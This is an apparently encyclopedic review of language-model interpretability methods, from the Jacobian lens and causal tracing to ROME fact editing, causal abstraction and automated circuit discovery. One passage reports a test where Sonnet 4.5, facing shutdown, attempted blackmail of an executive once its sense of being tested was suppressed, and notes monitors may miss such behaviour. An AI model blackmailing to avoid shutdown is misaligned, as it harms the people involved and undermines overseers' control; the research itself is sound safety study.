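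In an independent test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 did not help. The next-token result agrees with Anthropic's own comparison, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words up to five positions ahead, which is a more serious problem because its formula includes effects on later positions. The test did not involve unspoken steps or swaps, so it does not contradict the main claims about large models, but it gives no reason to expect that they hold for models with a few hundred million parameters.

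Results on newer open models are more favourable. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and recommends the lens mainly for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour. The Hugging Face article compares two lenses on a spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The logit lens shows "spider" after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24. The comparison uses one prompt and no intervention, so it supports only the claim that the Jacobian lens can read earlier layers.

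The method spread quickly because fitting it requires no labels and no large dictionary of features. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced open code for it on 6 July. Four days later, Lin and Chanin's *Welcome to the J-Space* (2026) made it available for 12 open models on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. By November, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) had used J-lens vectors to describe in words directions found by other methods.

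### What the Jacobian lens misses

The lens has one direction per token, so it can represent only concepts that fit into one token. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put the two together. The output is also an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication of how the model relates them. Some readings make no sense, and in roughly the first third of the network most are noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the averaged Jacobian fails to read them.

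These gaps matter most for safety monitoring. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", along with "leverage". Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional". After that, the model said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its suspicion was only one reason for its good behaviour. A transcript of its actions alone would not have revealed that reason.

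A concept's absence from the J-lens is much less informative than its presence. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right places, which requires some record of the line's length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the J-lens vectors that correspond to numbers did not move the line breaks. When asked directly for the length, the model gave it, and numbers did appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space.

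## Causal tracing and the editing of facts, 2020–2023

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside a model, they used a kind of experiment that researchers had begun running on language models in 2020. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) wanted to link a model's behaviour to its internal parts, but a probe's accuracy shows only a correlation. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, they adapted a method from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions.

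### Direct and indirect effects

A drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches. If patients take aspirin for the headaches and the aspirin also affects the disease, that part of the drug's effect is indirect, and the aspirin is the mediator. Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but they can rerun a language model on the same sentence with one thing changed.

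In the experiment by Vig and colleagues, a change of word takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin. The outcome is a measure of gender bias:

*y* = *p*("he") / *p*("she")

After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so *y* was about 0.14. With "man" instead of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and *y* was about 13.1. The total effect of the change is the proportional increase:

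total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effect through one neuron by keeping the word "nurse" but giving the neuron the value it has for "man". They measured the direct effect by changing the word to "man" and holding the neuron at its "nurse" value. If the new neuron value alone doubled *y* from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1.

They ran this on 2,873 sentences, built by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. The average total effect was between 97 and 225 in five trained versions of GPT-2 and 0.12 in an untrained one, so the bias comes from training. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

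For attention, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model can continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. They conclude that few components carry the bias. But they chose the heads by repeatedly adding the one that increased the effect most, and many of the remaining heads reduced it, so the other 134 may partly cancel one another rather than do nothing.

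### Activation patching step by step

Measuring an indirect effect in this way is a case of activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the general procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
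3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

If the third run gives "Paris" and the second does not, the replaced activation matters for the answer. A common score uses the logit difference, LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"):

patching effect = (LD<sub>patched</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (LD<sub>clean</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>)

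If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch restores half the preference for "Paris". Repeating the patched run for every component gives a map of where the model handles the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Some entries are trivial. Restoring the last vector at the last token always brings back the full answer, because only the unembedding comes after it.

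### Where GPT-2 recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version of patching they called causal tracing to investigate where a model stores facts. Causal tracing adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, such as "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", instead of changing the words. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, which is enough to prevent the model from identifying the subject.

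With invented probabilities for the answer "Seattle", a trace might look like this:

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.80 | |
| Corrupted | 0.05 | Total effect: 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 |
| Corrupted, with layer 15 restored at the last subject token | 0.50 | Indirect effect: 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| Corrupted, with layer 15 restored at "is" | 0.06 | Indirect effect: 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01 |

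The total effect here is how much probability the noise removes, and the indirect effect is how much of that probability returns when one activation is restored. In this example, restoring the vector at the last subject token recovers 60% of the loss, although the noise still affects everything else.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 1558M could complete, repeating each corruption with ten samples of noise. On average, the correct answer had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Two places in the network had large indirect effects:

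| Restored activations | Token | Average indirect effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | Last of the subject | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | Last of the subject | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | Last of the prompt | about 8 |

The effect at the end of the prompt was expected, since the model predicts the answer there, but the effect in the middle layers at the end of the subject was new. It occurs before the model processes "is in downtown", so the model seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle as soon as it reaches the end of the name.

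Restoring the residual stream does not show which part of a layer matters. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so the last three rows of the table show the results of restoring ten layers at once. Meng and colleagues also restored the stream at one layer while keeping all later MLP outputs for that token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring early layers then lost its effect, while restoring later layers kept most of it. This suggests that the MLPs in between turn a representation of the subject into the information needed for the answer. Freezing the attention outputs made no comparable difference.

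From this, they proposed that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it to the stream, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

Some facts departed from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", which is enough to recall Microsoft. For a fact about where Madame de Montesson died, it was mainly "Madame". GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) showed the same general pattern as GPT-2, but attention in their first layers mattered more.

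### Rewriting one fact with ROME

A trace concerns activations, whereas a stored fact must somehow be in the weights. To test their account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by altering one matrix in one MLP. The columns of this matrix, *W*, are the neurons' output vectors. ROME treats *W* as a memory, in which the neuron activations are a key *k* and the output *Wk* is the value stored under it. (These are not the keys and values of attention.)

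Suppose the new "fact" is that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME works in three steps:

1. The key *k*<sub>\*</sub> is the neurons' activation vector at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over texts with different random beginnings.
2. An optimiser searches for an output *v*<sub>\*</sub> that makes the model answer "Paris". It also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower.
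3. ROME changes *W* so that the key gives the new value.

The new matrix is

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>\*</sub>)ᵀ,  where Λ = (*v*<sub>\*</sub> − *Wk*<sub>\*</sub>) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>\*</sub>)ᵀ*k*<sub>\*</sub>)

*C* records how strongly the neurons are active on Wikipedia text and which ones are active together. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*<sub>\*</sub> gives exactly *v*<sub>\*</sub>, and of all the matrices that do this, *Ŵ* disturbs the existing memories least, as measured by squared error.

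Suppose there are two neurons, *C* is the identity matrix, *k*<sub>\*</sub> = (1, 0), and the edit should change the output from (3, 0) to (0, 3). Then Λ = (−3, 3), and only the first column of *W* changes. A subject with the key (0, 1) gets the same output as before. One with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change, which is why edits can spill over to similar subjects. *C*<sup>−1</sup> reduces this spillover by making smaller changes along directions that are common in ordinary text. In GPT-2 1558M, *W* has about 10 million entries, but the edit is "rank one", meaning that two vectors, with 8,000 numbers in total, describe all of it.

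Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, their new dataset of 21,919 false statements. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Efficacy is the success rate on the edited prompt, and the paraphrase score is the rate on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures how often the true answer still wins for similar subjects that the edit should not affect. The last column is the harmonic mean of these scores, all in percent, for GPT-2 1558M:

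| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND, a network trained to predict edits | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The other methods mostly either memorised the edited sentence or also changed the answers for related subjects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers compared texts generated after 50 edits. They found ROME's texts consistent with the new fact more often than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

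ROME edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best at the 18th layer, close to the peak of the causal traces. Meng and colleagues took this agreement to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Does the trace tell an editor where to edit?

The agreement held for averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested it one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Edits to this model usually target layers 4 to 9, but many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit has to replace a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where that fact's trace is strongest.

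Stronger traces did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the trace alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

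The first of these figures is less striking than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variance is probably the gap between the last layer and the rest. No measure could predict much among edits that nearly all succeed. But they also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer even when the subject's embeddings were noisy. The last of these goals matches causal tracing most closely. Across these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left far more for the trace to explain, but the trace added at most 3.2 percentage points.

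Hase and colleagues conclude that locating a fact and choosing where to edit it are different problems. Tracing measures where information about the fact is present as the model runs, which may not be where a change to the weights will alter the answer. Because layers add to the residual stream, an edit in layer 5 could add enough of "Paris" to outweigh the "Seattle" that layer 18 adds later. The edit would then work even though the trace had correctly located the fact in layer 18. On this explanation, ROME's success also does much less to confirm the tracing results, because an edit that succeeds in almost any layer cannot show which layer held the fact.

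The result fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP could store a given fact. Hase and colleagues consider a similar idea, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, but they find it puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers usually badly damages the model. They accept that tracing helped to identify the last subject token as important and that ROME works better there on average, but they found tracing useless for choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact. Their tests covered short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

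Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, are more sceptical about storage itself. They repeated the traces and found no separate early and late sites for many facts or for grammatical agreement. They also applied an earlier method, which had attributed each fact to between two and five "knowledge neurons", to BERT's choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those". It picked out one neuron for singular and one for plural. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made BERT less likely to predict "scattered", which is not plural but often comes before plural nouns. Editing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices.

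Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of which tokens go together, not knowledge. How far this differs from Meng and colleagues' claim depends on how strictly one defines "knowledge", but the grammar experiments show that these methods also work on more than facts. Niu and colleagues also reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism better may not help to change its behaviour. They argue that the edits fall short because they target only MLPs, not the rest of the circuit.

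### How much depends on the noise

The trace itself may also be misleading. Meng and colleagues had tried other kinds of noise and found much the same pattern, provided the noise was strong enough. Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower example, so that the corrupted prompt was still an ordinary sentence. When they restored MLPs at the last subject token in GPT-2 1558M, using 145 pairs of facts, the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

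They suspect that noise does more than remove information, because such embeddings never occur in training. Their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. Some heads copy the correct name, giving it 58% of their attention on clean prompts. After a replacement, these heads attended just as strongly to the other name. With noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that guide them brought the logit difference fully back after a replacement, but only about halfway back after noise.

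The measure of success matters as well. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the sum by the same sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Whether the last subject token stands out therefore depends partly on the scale. Measuring effects in probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already lowered the answer's probability to 3%, a harmful component can lower it by at most 3 more percentage points, however strong it is.

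Restoring several layers at once also sharpens the peak. With windows of three, five and ten MLPs, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the summed effects of restoring each layer separately. The layers may produce part of the effect jointly, or the window may keep corrupted information from passing between them. In either case, the result applies to the whole window rather than to its middle layer.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise, measuring logit differences instead of probabilities, and trying single layers before wide windows of layers. They do not call the original traces an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing tokens gave sharper peaks than adding noise. But the claim that facts are stored in a narrow band of middle layers rests on traces that used noise, probabilities and wide windows, and each of these choices made the band look narrower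 or more important in GPT-2.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

CounterFact's paraphrases test whether an edit survives a change of wording, but editing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. Niu and colleagues report an example from Yao and colleagues (2023), who edited a model to change a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then place his studies in Boston instead of Dublin. Editing methods passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple paraphrases.

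Niu and colleagues found failures even closer to the edited sentence. After a ROME edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had warned of the first problem: a statement and its reverse need separate edits. That makes sense if the MLP looks facts up by subject, because "Canada" and "Ottawa" then have different keys. The failures also mean that ROME changes the answer to a type of prompt rather than a belief about the world.

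*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for such consequences and found that the leading methods often failed to make the related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best, and it requires neither editing the model nor knowing where the fact is stored. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance falls with each additional step of reasoning from the edited fact. Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these unwanted changes mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal space, which need not match the relations people see between them. The overlapping keys in the two-neuron example would cause this kind of spillover.

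### Fact localisation in 2026

Researchers have since extended these methods beyond GPT-2. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to a language model that is not a transformer, and *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applied the three runs of causal tracing to models that process sound. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site dominated by attention, so the broad pattern is not unique to GPT-2. Switching off MLPs, a test that does not restore activations, also pointed to the early-to-middle layers.

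The exact layer has proved much less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three differently worded prompts and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Two prompts about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These layers fall in a similar region, but ROME needs a single layer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies models that divide their MLPs into experts. It still corrupts the subject with noise, but it selects layers on one set of facts and tests them on another to reduce the risk of choosing a layer that works only by chance.

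*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research deals with facts that have a subject, a relation and an object, because these are the easiest to change and score. It is unclear whether other things a model learns are arranged similarly inside the model.

Tracing still helps researchers choose where to edit, now usually a band of layers instead of one. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the original traces on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and edited layers 3 to 10, where the effects of freezing the MLPs and freezing attention differed most. It also compared eight candidate bands using 1,000 CounterFact edits made with MEMIT, Meng and colleagues' later method for changing many facts at once. Such a comparison measures how well edits work in each band, and Hase and colleagues' results suggest that it is a safer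 guide than tracing.

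## Stricter causal tests, 2021–2025

Causal tracing measures how much each location in a model matters for an answer, but it does not explain how the locations work together. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain a whole behaviour of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

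### The indirect-object circuit

Ordinary activation patching cannot tell whether a head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues separated these effects with path patching, which tests the connection from one head to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
2. Run the original again with the head's output taken from the other version and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Record what the receiver computes.
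3. Run the original once more, change only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

They started with the logits as the receiver and found the heads that write the answer. They then made those heads' queries the receiver, and continued backwards in this way. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
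| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it is "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal where the first "John" was |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", pass this signal to the name movers' queries, which steers them away from "John" |
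| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

Induction heads normally help continue a repeated pattern, but in this circuit their output serves mainly as a pointer to an earlier position.

To check what the S-inhibition heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names, a different name order, or both. The results roughly fitted a simple formula:

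logit difference ≈ 2.31 *S*<sub>pos</sub> + 0.99 *S*<sub>tok</sub>

*S*<sub>pos</sub> is 1 if the signal gives the subject's original position and −1 if it gives the other name's. *S*<sub>tok</sub> is 1 if the signal gives the subject's name, −1 if it gives the other name, and 0 if it gives an unrelated name. Reversing both signals should change the difference from 3.30 to −3.30, and the measured change was from 3.55 to −3.16. The heads rely more on where the repeated name was than on which name it was.

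### Backup heads and three scores

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over, including some that had contributed little before. With this kind of redundancy, an unchanged output doesn't show that the removed component was unimportant. The cause of the redundancy is unclear, but Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

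They scored the circuit in three ways to allow for this. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the model and *C* the circuit. To run *C*, they fixed the output of every head outside it at its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

| Criterion | Quantity | Desired value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | \|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)\| | Small | 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the difference |
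| Completeness | \|*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)\| for any set *K* of heads in the circuit | Small | Up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | \|*F*(*C*∖(*K*∪{*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)\| for each head *v* and some *K* | Large | At least 1% of the original difference |

Suppose a model has two identical circuits, and either is enough for the task. An explanation that includes only one is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that circuit from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left while the model still works, so the completeness score shows that the explanation left out a circuit.

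GPT-2's circuit passed this test when Wang and colleagues removed random heads or whole groups, but failed when they searched for the most damaging set, which produced a gap equal to 87% of the original logit difference. Faithfulness alone would have favoured a smaller circuit without backup or negative heads, whose faithfulness gap of 0.1 was smaller than the full circuit's. But it was less complete and did much worse when they removed random heads or groups.

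Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make GPT-2 fail. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. They also left the MLPs largely unexplained, although the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

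### Matching a network to an algorithm

Labels such as "duplicate-token head" are claims about what a component computes. Geiger and colleagues had proposed a way to test such claims in 2021, called causal abstraction. Researchers write down an algorithm, match each of its variables to a location in the network, and run interchange interventions, which patch a location with its value from another input. The algorithm undergoes the same swap, and the two outputs should agree:

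*A*<sub>V←s</sub>(*b*) = *N*<sub>L←s</sub>(*b*)

Here *b* is the input being processed, *s* is the source of the swapped value, *V* is a variable of the algorithm *A*, and *L* is the matching location in the network *N*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how well the outputs agree.

Geiger and colleagues tested this on a hard task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. An algorithm can solve it by comparing matching phrases, such as "angry baker" with "baker", and combining the results. A fine-tuned BERT model was 88.5% accurate and a recurrent network 46.3%. For each step of the algorithm, they tried a million swaps among 1,000 examples and looked for the largest subset in which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found substantial subsets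 in BERT for almost every step, and much smaller ones in the recurrent network. Choosing a subset after seeing the results favours the hypothesis, so the comparison between the networks is better evidence than either result alone.

Probes could detect the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. The swaps are therefore much more informative about where the network uses the relation.

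One limitation, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, was that researchers had to guess which locations to test. A variable may also be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions to swap. For a single direction *v* of length 1, the swap is

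*h*′ = *h*<sub>b</sub> + ((*h*<sub>s</sub> − *h*<sub>b</sub>)·*v*) *v*

Suppose a network represents a variable as the sum of two neurons. With *h*<sub>b</sub> = (3, 1), *h*<sub>s</sub> = (5, 7) and *v* = (1, 1)/√2, swapping the component along *v* gives (7, 5). The sum is 12, as in the source, and the difference between the neurons is 2, as in the original. Swapping either neuron alone would have changed both the sum and the difference. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find the directions whose swaps best match the algorithm's predictions.

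In its first two experiments, DAS found perfect matches for whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another. But the entailment representation could be broken down into the identities of the two words, so a perfect score does not show that a network stores a variable in the form the algorithm uses. DAS required researchers to choose the number of directions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this choice with a learned mask and applied the method to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters.

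### When a successful swap misleads

Searching for directions that work creates a new risk. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion", in which a swap changes the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. A network with three hidden values is enough to show it:

```
hidden values:  h1 = x     h2 = 0     h3 = x
output:         0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3
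```

The output is always *x*, and all of it comes through *h*3. The direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 has no *h*3 component. If we swap along *v* from the input 5 into the input 1, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the input 5, so the swap appears to succeed completely. It works because *h*1 varies with the input but does not affect the output, while *h*2 affects the output but is zero unless we intervene. Swapping *h*1 or *h*2 alone would not change the output.

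Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They connected the factual case to rank-one editing, where changing a layer can alter an answer even if the model does not normally retrieve the fact there. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not predict where edits would work. They also showed a case where subspace patching succeeded, using the known indirect-object circuit as a guide.

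Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DAS, published a reply in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it included reasonable explanations, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The three-value network still shows that a successful swap is not enough to establish that a model normally uses a direction. It is less clear how often the problem affects carefully trained and tested directions.

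A further objection concerns the form of the map between network and algorithm. In May 2025, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues) presented the theory of causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The theory does not require the map to be linear, although DAS uses a rotation. Later that year, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues) proved that, under certain assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be any invertible function. With sufficiently flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task, even though they could not perform the task.

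The reason is similar to the problem with powerful probes. If an activation still determines the input, a complex map can compute the algorithm's variable on its own and then find an activation that produces the desired output. Restricting the map to rotations prevents much of this, but assumes that the model represents the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers therefore need to compare a high score with the same map's score on an untrained model.

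### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test one variable at a time, checking whether the output changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole hypothesis at once by making every replacement that should leave the model's performance unchanged if the hypothesis is correct. Redwood, a non-profit AI safety organisation, is also where Wang and colleagues worked on the indirect-object circuit.

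Suppose a network takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D combines the answers with "or". For the input (5, 6, 7), researchers can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because both inputs begin with a number above 3. The third number should not matter if the hypothesis is right, so they can replace it with any other. The algorithm works back from the output, making such replacements at every step and choosing at random among inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If performance falls, the hypothesis is incomplete.

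Redwood replaced a component's activations with activations from other inputs, rather than zeros or averages, because it was testing the claim that the component carries no relevant information about the original input. Setting the component to zero also removes its usual background contribution, which later layers may need.

The first test used a small transformer that decides whether parentheses are balanced. Scores were scaled so that 100% matched the original model's loss and 0% matched its loss with shuffled labels. Three versions of the hypothesis scored between 72% and 88%, and the most detailed scored lowest. The second test examined induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. The simple account, in which the key comes from the previous token and the query and value from the current one, scored only 35%. Allowing the heads to match three consecutive tokens and adding several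 other pathways raised this to 86%. Redwood ran this test on tokens where induction was likely to help, so the 35% score is strong evidence against the simple account as a complete explanation of the heads' behaviour.

Causal scrubbing can give a high score to a hypothesis that names the wrong feature, because it cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out components that reduce performance, such as the negative name movers. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

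The method had little direct influence, though other researchers used it successfully on small models. A co-author later commented on the post that the results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability, and recommended judging methods by their performance on practical tasks. Another comment on the results read, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A researcher still cannot tell from a score of 86% whether the missing 14% is a minor detail or a mechanism that matters in unusual cases.

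### Automating the search

All these tests need a hypothesis, and finding the indirect-object circuit by hand had taken considerable effort. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections. Researchers still choose the behaviour, the prompts and the level of detail. Their algorithm, ACDC, then starts at the output and works backwards:

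1. Remove one connection by replacing what passes through it with its value from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the output distribution moves from the original model's, using KL divergence.
3. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection out permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the remaining connections.

One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

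ACDC's results depended heavily on its settings. On two small transformers built to run known algorithms, it performed poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one case, the order in which it tested connections also mattered. For GPT-2, Conmy and colleagues used circuits found by hand as the correct answers, although these may be incomplete or too large. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

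Testing 32,000 connections separately takes about as many runs of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient. If *m* is the measure of performance and *a* an activation, then

effect ≈ (*a*<sub>corrupted</sub> − *a*<sub>clean</sub>) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get all the gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the method to the connections between model components. Averaged over the paper's tasks, this recovered known circuits better than ACDC and the other methods compared.

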